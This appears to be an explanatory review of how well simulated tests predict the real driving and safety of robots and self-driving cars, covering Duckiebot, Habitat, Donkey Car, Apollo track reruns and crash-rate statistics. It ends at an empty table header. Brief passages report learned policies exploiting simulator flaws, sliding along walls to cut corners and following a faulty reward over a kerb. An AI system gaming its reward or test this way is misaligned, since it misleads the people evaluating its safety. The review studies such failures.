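CARLA is a detailed driving simulator with full-size cars, weather and city streets. In *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Buitenweg (2025) asked whether the much simpler Gym-Duckietown could predict how policies trained in CARLA would drive a real Duckiebot. The policies controlled only the steering, at constant speed. He measured how often each completed a lap in both simulators and in ten trials on the robot.

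The policies received colour images, greyscale images, or segmented images in which every pixel has a label such as "lane" or "background". The table covers the policies trained in CARLA.

| Images | Policies | Laps completed in CARLA | In Gym-Duckietown | On the robot | SRCC, Gym-Duckietown and robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 8 | 100% | 18–75% | 0–80% | 0.80 |
| Greyscale | 8 | 73–100% | 0–51% | 0–50% | 0.41 |
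| Segmented | 4 | 100% | 50–61% | 50–60% | 0.89 |

CARLA's scores could not rank the eight colour policies, however realistic its graphics, because all eight completed every lap there. Two of them never completed a lap on the robot. Gym-Duckietown ranked them better, probably in part because its track closely matched the real one.

The correlations look stronger than the data justify. Three of the four segmented-image policies completed five of ten real laps and the fourth completed six, so the coefficient of 0.89 depends on a single lap. Among the colour policies, removing the best one lowers the correlation from 0.80 to about 0.53. Two other colour policies completed 20% of their laps in Gym-Duckietown, but on the robot one completed half its laps and the other completed none.

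Simulated scores can also mislead when a policy is tested in the same simulator it was trained in. Buitenweg trained some baseline policies in Gym-Duckietown. One that used greyscale images completed 84% of its laps in the simulator but only 10% on the robot. A similar policy that used colour images completed 99% in the simulator and 100% on the robot, so the simulated scores alone would not have shown that the greyscale policy was unfit to drive.

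Buitenweg also tried to predict transfer without driving, by comparing the internal features that different networks had learned. This was unreliable, because networks with similar features often performed differently. He concludes that the intermediate simulator gives a useful early estimate but can't replace real tests. The simulator did expose some specific faults. For example, one policy had trouble with right turns in Gym-Duckietown and then on the robot.

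### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using a wheeled indoor robot that had to reach given points in a room. They set out cardboard obstacles in three arrangements, made a 3D scan of each, and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator used for a 2019 competition. Nine policies then made the same journeys in the real room and in the simulator. The 405 real runs took 40.5 hours.

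With the competition's settings, the SRCC for success rate was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while real success rates varied widely. The researchers also used a score that gives a successful run one point, or less if the route is longer than necessary. For this score the SRCC was 0.60, and 9 of the 36 pairs of policies changed order between simulation and reality.

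Much of the problem came from collisions. When a simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall, whereas the real robot stopped on contact. Policies learned to cut corners by sliding, and because the software measured each step as a straight line, some routes appeared shorter than the shortest possible route.

Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. With the best combination, which had no sliding and no movement error, the SRCC rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score, and the number of reversed pairs fell to five. The table shows the route score for four of the policies and the average of all nine.

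| Policy | Real robot | Simulator with sliding | Simulator without sliding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best on the robot | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Colour camera, trained with sliding | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Estimated depth, trained with sliding | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Worst on the robot | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Average of all nine | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

When the simulator allowed sliding, two policies scored within 0.01 of the best one, although they did much worse on the robot. Turning sliding off gave the best policy a clear lead, but it lowered the simulated score of the policy that used estimated depth too far, from well above its real score to well below it.

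Kadian and colleagues used the same nine policies to choose the settings and to measure the improvement. With 22 combinations to choose from, some of the gain may be luck. A fair test would use new policies. Still, the change to sliding has a clear physical reason, which makes it more convincing than an unexplained change found by search. The other choice is harder to explain, since real robots do have movement errors. The researchers suggest their model of those errors was wrong.

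Even a perfect SRCC here would provide little information about harm, because a run counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal, with up to 40 collisions allowed on the way.

### Newer tests with robot arms

Much of the recent evidence comes from robot arms, and many of the correlations between simulated and real results are high. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 across 752 real attempts to pick up objects. Its correlations for opening and closing things are also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports a strong correlation across six scenes built both physically and in simulation.

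*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong correlations between simulated and real scores, this time for a learned simulator, though policies scored slightly higher in simulation. The comparison included partly trained versions of the policies, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve because a half-trained policy will score worse than a finished one in almost any simulator.

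Simulated results seem to predict real ones much better when the simulated task closely matches the real one. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared robots that used different ready-made image-processing networks. On a general simulated benchmark, the correlation with real results was −0.475, so networks that did better in simulation tended to do worse on real robots. In simulations built to mirror the real experiments, the correlation was 0.895.

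How closely a simulator's ranking matches the real one also depends on the type of test. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies that follow written instructions in three simulators and on a real robot arm. The table shows the rank correlation, which is 1 if the simulator and the real arm rank the five policies in the same order and −1 if the order is exactly reversed.

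| What the testers changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance of the scene | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Objects to handle | 0.5 | Not tested | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies exactly as the real tests did when the wording changed, but its ranking was unrelated to the real one when the appearance changed. How well a simulator predicts the real ranking therefore depends on the kind of test. The individual figures are also uncertain, because five policies in random order would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, and the real results come from only five attempts per policy, task and type of change.

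Training the policies briefly on REALM data raised REALM's average correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Too much of this training could hide how well a policy copes with new conditions, because the policy may memorise fixed movements.

### Success rates and safety violations

Nearly all of these correlations concern how well a policy does its job. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also measured how often robot arms broke safety rules during household tasks, for example by spilling something or hitting an object. In simulation, between 6% and 21% of successful attempts broke a rule, and two policies with almost the same success rate had violation rates six percentage points apart. Peng and colleagues also tested a physical arm, and the results partly agreed with the simulator's. They consider the simulator a useful but imperfect guide to real safety problems.

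A simulator could predict task success well but safety violations badly. Correlating simulated and real rates of safe success might not reveal this, because a policy has to complete a task to complete it safely. Differences in skill can then produce a high correlation even if the simulator gives no useful information about violations.

Inactivity can make a policy look safe, which complicates the measurement. Some policies that had not been trained for the task appeared 78% to 83% safe in simulation, largely because they often never touched anything. In attempts where they did touch something, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. If a policy is more or less active on the physical arm than in the simulator, that alone will change its violation rate.

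The driving and navigation studies correlate simulated and real results for laps, success and route scores. None reports whether the policies with the fewest simulated collisions also had the fewest real ones, so the studies don't test whether simulation predicts harm.

### "Doomed to succeed"

Roboticists have long distrusted simulation. Paull and Courchesne's *On Assessing the Value of Simulation for Robotics* cites the common saying that "simulators are doomed to succeed" and the resulting view that robotics research based on them is unscientific. Critics object that developers can keep adjusting a method until it works in the simulator, whether or not it works elsewhere. Buitenweg's eight colour policies, which were all perfect in CARLA, fit this description well.

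Paull and Courchesne reply that a simulator's value depends on the task, and that it needs to reproduce only what matters for that task. They also argue that simulators can be used to train policies, and that researchers can judge this use by the number of real trials it saves. This is a good answer for training, because the PLV counts a policy as trained only once it performs well on the real robot, so success in the simulator alone can't inflate the PLV.

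A simulator's predictions remain in doubt until someone has compared them with real results, which takes much of the real testing that the simulator was meant to avoid. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its simulated ranking against reality on only one task with three policies, because accurately recreating all its simulated scenes in the physical world would have been very hard.

Real-world rankings are hardest to check when failures are rare. A tester needs about 2,300 laps with each policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a real failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, at the usual 5% significance level. At half a minute per lap, that is 19 hours of driving per policy, which is feasible with Duckiebots. For rates of one and two in a million, the tester would need more than 23 million laps with each policy, or about 22 years of continuous driving per policy.

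## Model and full-size cars: simulated training and simulated failures tried in reality

A good ranking helps a developer choose between policies, but the developer can't tell from it whether a particular simulated crash would also happen on the road, or whether a drive that was safe in simulation would also be safe there. Three research teams checked this by taking policies or tests from a simulator to physical vehicles, two using full-size cars and one using a model car.

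### A full-size car trained in CARLA

In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving*, Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues (2019) trained policies in CARLA and ran them in a passenger car at 15 to 30 kilometres an hour. Most policies controlled the steering directly, while a conventional controller held the speed constant. Ten times a second, the policy received a small image from one front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, and a navigation command such as "turn left". It also received a copy of the image in which a separate network had labelled each pixel as road, road marking or anything else. That network was the only component trained on real images.

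Each policy trained on about 100 million simulated frames, or 115 days of driving. The simulated streets had no moving cars or pedestrians. The reward was for following a set route, and an episode ended if the car strayed more than 5 metres from it or hit an obstacle. The team measured the real car's maximum steering angle and steering delay, and set CARLA to match.

The real tests used nine routes totalling about 2.5 kilometres, four of which had simulated copies in the training data. Ten policy designs made more than 400 drives. If these were spread evenly over the routes, they covered about 110 kilometres. A safety driver took over whenever a situation looked risky, and the team measured the share of the distance the car drove without intervention.

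This measure is hard to interpret as evidence of safety. The routes had ordinary traffic, which was absent from the policies' training, so some interventions were unavoidable. The measure also doesn't distinguish takeovers that prevented a crash from those that were only precautions. On a 280-metre route, a policy that needs a takeover for 3 metres in front of a pedestrian still scores 99%.

### Which scores predicted real driving

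Osiński and colleagues report that simulated results poorly predicted real performance, with simulated and real scores only weakly correlated among the policies that drove decently.

A simpler test without a simulator gave a better indication of real driving performance. The team recorded a human driving seven of the routes, showed each recorded frame to the policies, and averaged the absolute difference between their steering and the human's. Policies with smaller errors tended to drive further without intervention, though Osiński and colleagues call the result statistically weak. This result is surprising because a policy's steering in this test doesn't affect which images it sees next. The test may have worked because the images came from the real camera.

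The policy trained with the least visual variation was the worst of the ten on the road, although it had been easier and faster to train. This agrees with the Duckiebot results. But two policies trained with random variations in steering response and delay also did badly, and the one with memory did slightly worse than the one without. The team suspects that the variations didn't match what the real car needed. Scores on the real car were very noisy, so comparisons between individual designs are uncertain.

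A simulated score can hide faults that appear on real footage. CARLA's first two towns had only double-line road markings, and policies trained there did not respond to single lines in real footage. The team corrected this by adding maps with single lines.

The other fault came from the reward. The simulator joined the checkpoints on each route with straight lines, and on one bend the checkpoints were so far apart that the line crossed a kerb. The team noticed the mistake only when the real car drove over the kerb too. The simulator had predicted the car's behaviour very accurately, but the behaviour was correct according to the reward, so more simulated driving with the same reward would not have exposed the fault. A separate safety property that forbade touching the kerb could have.

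Six years later, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveyed around 100 papers that used CARLA. It lists transfer to real cars and safety guarantees among the field's persistent problems.

### The same network designs in simulation and on a Donkey Car

The Donkey Car is a one-sixteenth-scale self-driving model car with its own simulator. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) built a simulated copy of an 11-metre track and tested three well-known steering networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch, on both tracks. They trained each design once on 30 laps of human driving in the simulator and once on 30 laps of human driving on the real track. The two versions had the same structure but different weights, so some of the differences between simulated and real results may come from training.

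All six networks drove 50 laps in ordinary conditions without leaving the road. The distributions of their steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and reality, but the distributions of their positions on the road differed. The real car took sharper angles and corrected its steering more often. A developer who compared only the steering commands would have concluded that the behaviour transferred well.

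To cause failures, Stocco and colleagues altered the camera images while the car drove. They used 19 kinds of changes, such as blur or fog, at five strengths. They also tried adversarial attacks, which add a pattern calculated to push the network's steering to one side. Software made the same kinds of changes to the simulated and real camera images, so the physical car never drove through actual fog. The study had 642 one-lap runs, half of them in simulation. The table shows the number of laps on which the car never left the road, for all three designs combined.

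| Change to the image | Laps in each setting | Clean laps in simulation | Clean laps on the real track |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blur | 75 | 21 | 13 |
| Brightness, contrast or colour | 45 | 18 | 7 |
| Noise | 60 | 15 | 17 |
| Weather | 60 | 4 | 7 |
| Lower image quality | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| Adversarial attack | 36 | 4 | 14 |

The simulator underestimated the problems caused by blur and light and overestimated those caused by adversarial attacks. Stocco and colleagues suggest that simulated images are easier to attack because their pixels are clean and predictable.

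They also gave each run a severity score, which depended on whether the car returned to the road and how early in the lap it left. Among the 285 conditions other than attacks, the score was the same in both settings for 165 (58%), worse on the real track for 76 (27%) and worse in simulation for 44 (15%). The 58% is less impressive than it looks because many conditions, such as the weather changes, were so harsh that both cars failed, leaving little room for the scores to differ.

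None of the 36 attacks was more severe on the real track than in simulation. But they used one attack method on one track, which is too little evidence for Stocco and colleagues' conclusion that developers can reliably test such attacks in simulation alone. Even if the 36 tests were independent, up to 8% of such attacks could be worse in reality.

### Choosing which tests to repeat

Stocco and colleagues also looked for a way to choose which simulated tests to repeat on the physical car. They ran each network several times on the same image, switching off random parts of the network each time, and used the spread of the steering outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

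The simulated car drove a clean lap in 86 conditions, but the real car failed in 25 of them. Repeating only the conditions with above-median uncertainty in simulation would have found 21 of the 25 failures with 42 real runs instead of 86.

All four missed failures were serious, meaning the car left the track and did not return. The paper reports that the method misses 5% of failures, but this figure is 4 out of all 86 conditions. The method missed 19% of the 21 serious failures. It is a sensible way to decide what to test first, but it does not justify skipping the remaining tests.

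### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues repeated simulated tests on a real, full-size Lincoln. The car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system that combines learned perception with separate modules for prediction and planning, so the study tested a modular system rather than one learned policy. In every test, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and walked on. The tests differed in when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she paused.

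The researchers wrote the scenario and its safety rule in formal languages that software can check automatically. The rule required the car's centre to always stay more than 2.5 metres from the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the centre, so a breach in front of the car is close to a collision, while one at its side leaves more room. The car broke the rule in 2% of 1,294 simulated tests.

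Fremont and colleagues repeated seven simulated tests on a track in California, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road. They chose two that had failed in simulation (F), three that had passed but were close to failing ones (M), and two that had passed and were surrounded by other safe tests (S).

| Test | Closest distance in simulation | Track runs | Closest distance on the track | Unsafe track runs |
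| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F1 | 2.23 m | 4 | 2.06–6.19 m | 2 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 4 | 1.58–3.24 m | 3 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 2 | 7.20–7.89 m | 0 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 5 | 3.40–14.38 m | 0 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 3 | 1.94–6.36 m | 1 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 3 | 2.79–8.50 m | 0 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 2 | 6.36–9.00 m | 0 |

The real outcome matched the simulated label in 5 of the 8 runs of unsafe tests (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy, and in 14 of the 15 runs of safe tests (93.3%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 24% to 91% for the unsafe tests and 68% to almost 100% for the safe tests. Repeated runs of the same test are also not fully independent.

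M3 is the most worrying result. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 metres away, farther than in one of the two tests chosen as robustly safe. But its first run on the track was a near miss.

### Why track and simulation disagreed

Part of the disagreement came from the test equipment. The platform could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so a person pressed a button when a countdown ended. Satellite positioning errors could also shift the car's starting position slightly.

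To separate these errors from the simulator's, Fremont and colleagues re-simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Other possible causes are differences in the laser sensor's data, the rendered images and the computers that ran Apollo.

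Even the five runs of the same simulation differed. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from its connection to the simulator. A test can therefore be safe in one simulated run and unsafe in the next, especially near the limit.

The recordings from the track also suggest why the car behaved unsafely. In four of the six unsafe runs, the planner switched between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking her. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that she would walk around the car. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. These faults need different repairs, and the simulated label "unsafe" doesn't identify which fault will occur.

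### False alarms and missed failures

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a simulated test can mislead. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not recur in reality. False confidence arises when the simulator misses a failure that the real system has. The results of the two driving experiments can be sorted into these categories. The published totals for the Donkey Car differ slightly between tables, so its false alarm count is approximate.

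| Experiment | Simulated failures that did not recur | Simulated successes that failed in reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donkey Car with altered images | About 18 of 199 (9%) | 25 of 86 (29%) |
| Full-size car and pedestrian | 3 of 8 runs (38%) | 1 of 15 runs (7%) |

The opposite patterns in the two rows can reflect different failure rates, so they don't show that one simulator overpredicted failure and the other underpredicted it. The Donkey Car failed under 72% of the altered images on the real track. When most real tests end in failure, a simulated failure is usually right and a simulated success is often wrong. Failures were much rarer in the pedestrian scenario, which pushes both shares the other way.

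A small share of missed failures can still be a large number. Suppose that Fremont and colleagues had taken all 1,294 tests to the track once each, and that the shares from their 23 runs held:

unsafe in simulation: 26 tests × 5/8 ≈ 16 real failures

safe in simulation: 1,268 tests × 1/15 ≈ 85 real failures

More than four-fifths of the real failures would then come from tests that were safe in simulation. This figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single near miss. Across the confidence interval for the share of simulation-safe tests that fail in reality, the number of missed failures ranges from about 2 to 400. The four-fifths figure is also probably too high, since 10 of the 15 safe runs repeated tests chosen for being close to unsafe ones. But the calculation shows why "93.3% of safe tests stayed safe" is not enough to establish a low risk.

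The two errors also have very different consequences. Pursuing a false alarm, a failure that exists only in the simulator, wastes a lot of work. On the test track, about eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for around 25 runs. A false alarm can also lead engineers to change a policy that was driving well.

A failure that simulation misses has no consequences during testing, but it may hurt someone later. It is also less likely to be discovered than a false alarm, because developers have an obvious reason to repeat a simulated crash on the track but much less reason to repeat a simulated success. Fremont and colleagues found M3 only because they spent most of their track time on tests that the car had already passed in simulation.

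### One driving network in four settings

A later Donkey Car study avoided the problem of separately trained networks. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested one camera-based network, trained on about 180,000 real images, and one modular system that detects obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor. Each drove around obstacles in up to four settings:

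- entirely in simulation
- with a real car on the floor that received only simulated sensor data
- with a real car and real sensor data, into which software inserted simulated obstacles (mixed reality)
- with a real car and real obstacles.

The table gives the share of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

| System and course | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
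| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, obstacles on straights | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

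With an obstacle on a bend, the same camera network failed every simulated run but passed every real one. It then passed every simulated run in an unfamiliar room and failed all the real ones. A single correction, such as halving the simulated failure rate, could not fix both errors.

The researchers traced the failures that simulation missed to the modular system's perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real car. The simulated sensor had been unrealistically good, which hid the weakness.

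The simulator also got the car's movement wrong. On left turns, the simulated car's turning radius was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. Driving a real car on the floor removes this error, but that setting still gave misleading results, so images and sensor data seem to have mattered more here than movement. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all six rows. However, it requires a physical car, a motion-tracking system and space to drive, and the study covered only three courses with a few runs on each.

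*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reports a similar pattern. Participating engineers say that a simulator may be good enough to test planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing. They think newer techniques such as Gaussian splatting can narrow the gap between simulation and reality but not close it.

### When two simulators disagree

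Running the same test in two simulators is cheaper than running it on a track. If the results differ, either at least one simulator is wrong about that test or the outcome varies from run to run. Simulators often give different results, partly because developers build them for different purposes. Klüner and colleagues note that simulators designed for realistic sensor data often model other vehicles only roughly, for instance by moving them along preplanned paths.

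*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) looked for failures that occur in more than one simulator, and found them more effectively by searching with several simulators together than with one. Many failures in one simulator, Udacity, did not recur in the others, which the paper tentatively attributes to differences in how the simulated vehicles move. It recommends that testers rerun at least the failures on their final list in a second simulator, and that test descriptions specify the vehicle's characteristics.

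This advice reduces false alarms but can increase missed failures. Suppose two simulators each reproduce 70% of real failures and raise a false alarm on 20% of harmless tests, and their errors are independent.

| A test counts as a failure if it fails in | Real failures found | Harmless tests flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One simulator alone | 70% | 20% |
| Both simulators | 49% | 4% |
| Either simulator | 91% | 36% |

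Acting only on failures that appear in both simulators suits a team that wants to use its repair time well. A team deciding whether a car is safe enough to release should investigate a failure in either one. The simulators' errors won't be independent, because both may leave out the same glare or delay. A second simulator therefore finds fewer extra failures than the table indicates, and agreement between the two is weaker evidence.

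*SimFusion* (2026) applies the same distinction to a fast, simple simulator and a slower, more detailed one. If a failure occurs only in the simple simulator, the search wastes effort on it. If it occurs only in the detailed one, a search that relies on the simple one misses it, which *SimFusion* describes as more critical. The method therefore uses the detailed simulator whenever the two are likely to disagree. This saves computing time, but the method treats the detailed simulator's results as the truth, so it misses failures that occur only in reality.

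### From a model car to a full-size one

Much of the most detailed evidence on false alarms and missed failures comes from model cars, whose weight and suspension differ greatly from those of full-size cars. The researchers behind the 2025 study expect full-size cars to have similar problems, though of a different magnitude, but did not test this.

Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, only one examined whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one. Only 61 reported more than one type of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic the images look can't show whether more realistic images lead to fewer missed failures.

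## Public roads: what simulation adds to the evidence on crash risk

About one person dies for every 90 million miles driven on US roads. Even a large fleet of driverless cars would therefore have very few deaths, and a developer can't wait for them before deciding whether new software is safe. A simulator can produce millions of dangerous situations without hurting anyone. But its estimate of a crash rate is only accurate to the extent that simulated crashes match real ones, and the track reruns showed that they sometimes don't.

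### How many miles without a death

In 2016, the US research organisation RAND calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. Its benchmark came from 2013, when 32,719 people died in road crashes, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The zero-failure formula for clean laps works for miles too. With a benchmark of λ deaths per mile, the distance needed without a death, at 95% confidence, is

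m = 3.00 / λ = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries takes only about 3.9 million miles.

The benchmark has changed little since then. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US, and the National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, each publish early estimates. The table draws on NHTSA (2026) for the full years, NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) for the first quarter of 2026, and the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*.

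| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 (RAND) | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2024 (NHTSA) | 1.19 | 252 million |
| 2025 (NHTSA) | 1.10 | 272 million |
| First quarter of 2026 (NHTSA) | 0.99 | 303 million |
| First half of 2026 (National Safety Council) | 1.12 | 267 million |

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven about that far, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. That doesn't settle the question, because the test requires a record with no deaths. A single death would raise the requirement from 272 million miles to about 431 million. Waymo does not report deaths separately, and it considers its mileage still too low for a statistically significant result on deaths.

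The test is also strict. A fleet five times as safe as the benchmark would still average 0.6 deaths in 272 million miles, so it would fail the test 45% of the time.

The national death rate is a rough benchmark for a taxi fleet. It includes freeways and country roads, whereas Waymo's published comparisons cover surface streets in five metropolitan areas. The national rate also counts deaths differently from a fleet's rate, so a fleet that drove exactly like the average person would look worse than average. When two cars collide and someone dies, the national rate divides that one death by the miles of all cars, but a fleet that owns only one of the two cars counts the whole death against its own miles. Waymo illustrates the difference with police-reported crashes of every kind in 2022, when the US had 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

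The software also keeps changing. One Waymo release in 2025 ran for about 11 weeks before the company began to replace it. At two million miles a week, roughly the fleet's pace at the time, it would have driven 22 million miles, over which the benchmark predicts 0.24 deaths. The total of 271.3 million miles combines a long series of different releases, of which the newest always has the shortest record.

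### Sampling dangerous situations more often

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as real ones, so simply simulating more traffic is a slow way to find crashes. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test, then gives each result less weight, so that the final estimate still refers to ordinary driving. If a situation x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, its weight is

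w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimate from n tests is

crash rate = (1/n) Σ w(x_i) c_i

where c_i is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 100,000, and the car hits her in 1% of those cases. The crash rate is then one in 10 million trips, and a tester would have to simulate a billion ordinary trips to see about 100 crashes. If the pedestrian instead steps out in half of the tests, 20,000 tests are enough. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002, so 100 crashes give

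100 × 0.00002 / 20,000 = 0.0000001

This is the correct rate, from 50,000 times fewer tests.

A real drive is harder to reweight because it consists of many decisions by many road users. Its weight is the product of the ratios for all the decisions the tester altered. A ratio of 1.1 for each of 100 decisions gives a weight of nearly 14,000, and a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. A few drives with huge weights would then dominate the estimate.

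In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues addressed this by training the simulated drivers to behave dangerously only at critical moments and normally the rest of the time, which keeps most of the ratios at 1. They report that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also drove a real car on test tracks among simulated vehicles, so that errors in simulating the car's own movement could not affect the result.

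Reweighting corrects for how often a situation occurs in the test, but not for what happens in it. In the example, if a real camera detects the pedestrian later than the simulated one and the car actually hits her 5% of the time, the estimate is five times too low, however many tests the simulator runs. The tester also needs to know how often each situation really occurs to set the weights. If pedestrians step out three times as often as the tester assumed, the estimate is three times too low. The estimate also omits any hazard that the simulator never produces.

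### Pairing real drives with simulated copies

Real tests can correct some of these errors. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, describe a method for combining a small number of real drives with a large number of simulated ones. For each of n real drives, the tester records a result F, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and then simulates the same drive to get a result G. The tester also simulates k further drives that have no real counterpart. The estimate of the real average is

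average F + β × (average G in the extra simulations − average G in the paired ones)

where β is a number that depends on how closely F follows G.

Suppose 100 real drives have an average closest distance of 10 metres, and their simulated copies have an average of 9. In 10,000 other simulated drives, the average is 9.5. The 100 drives were therefore slightly closer encounters than usual, and with β = 1 the corrected estimate is 10 + (9.5 − 9) = 10.5 metres. The simulator puts the cars a metre too close together, but this constant error cancels out because it appears in both simulated averages. The method is therefore much less sensitive to simulator error than using the simulated average directly.

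With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of F / n) × (1 − r² × k / (k + n))

where r is the correlation between the real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, the fraction k / (k + n) approaches 1, and the variance falls by the factor 1 − r². For r = 0.9, this is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the tester needs about five times fewer real drives for the same precision.

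| Correlation r | Variance that remains | Reduction in real tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 times fewer |
| 0.7 | 51% | 2 times fewer |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 times fewer |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 times fewer |

The benefit is small unless the correlation is high. At several of the correlations reported for model robots and robot arms, simulation would save less than half of the real tests. Those correlations were calculated across the average scores of different policies, but this method needs the correlation across individual drives by one policy.

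Luo and colleagues tried the method on real driving recordings, using a simulator that rebuilds the recorded scenes. At intersections, they had 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulated ones. Real and simulated values for the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Real driving alone would have taken 807 drives to reach the same precision. More simulated drives would have reduced the variance further, because 781 extra drives limited the reduction to 85% even with a perfect correlation.

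Such a high correlation is less surprising than it looks, because the simulator started from a recording of the same drive, with the same traffic in the same places. The same driving policy also controlled the car in both the drive and the simulation. A new policy might move the car away from the recorded path, where the simulator has to generate more of the scene.

The method helped very little on a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how accurately the robot walked at a commanded speed in 200 real tests, and the results had a correlation of only 0.07 with those from simulation. They used 50 of the tests to train a small network that predicted the real result from the simulated one and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They equate the improvement with running 38% more real tests, but that figure doesn't count the 50 training tests. The variance of the estimate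 was only about 6% lower than it would have been from averaging all 200 tests.

### Why the correlation is hard to measure for crashes

Every drive gives a useful measurement of closest distance, but a crash is a yes-or-no result that is almost always "no", which weakens the method.

When failures are rare, false alarms sharply lower the correlation between simulated and real results. Suppose the real car fails in one test in 1,000, and the simulator reproduces 90% of these failures and raises a false alarm in only one harmless test in 1,000. The correlation is then just 0.65, which reduces the number of real tests needed by a factor of only 1.7. If false alarms occur in 1% of harmless tests, the correlation falls to 0.27 and the tester needs only 7% fewer real tests.

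The tester also needs real failures to measure the correlation. In 1,000 paired tests with that car, there is a 37% chance of seeing no real failures, in which case the real results are all identical and the correlation is undefined. To see 30 failures, the tester would need about 30,000 real tests. At the 2025 benchmark for deaths, seeing 30 deaths would take 2.7 billion miles, and by then the tester could estimate the death rate to within about 36% from the real record alone.

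Instead of crashes, testers can measure more common events, such as hard braking or near misses. A high correlation for near misses is useful evidence about near misses, but the worst crashes may have other causes, such as an object the camera never detected. Luo and colleagues restrict their claims to average performance and leave extreme risks to future work. They also assume that the real and simulated drives are a fair sample of deployment, but acknowledge that testers usually prefer to collect interesting or dangerous cases.

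### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and weights the human crash rates toward the districts where its cars drive most.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
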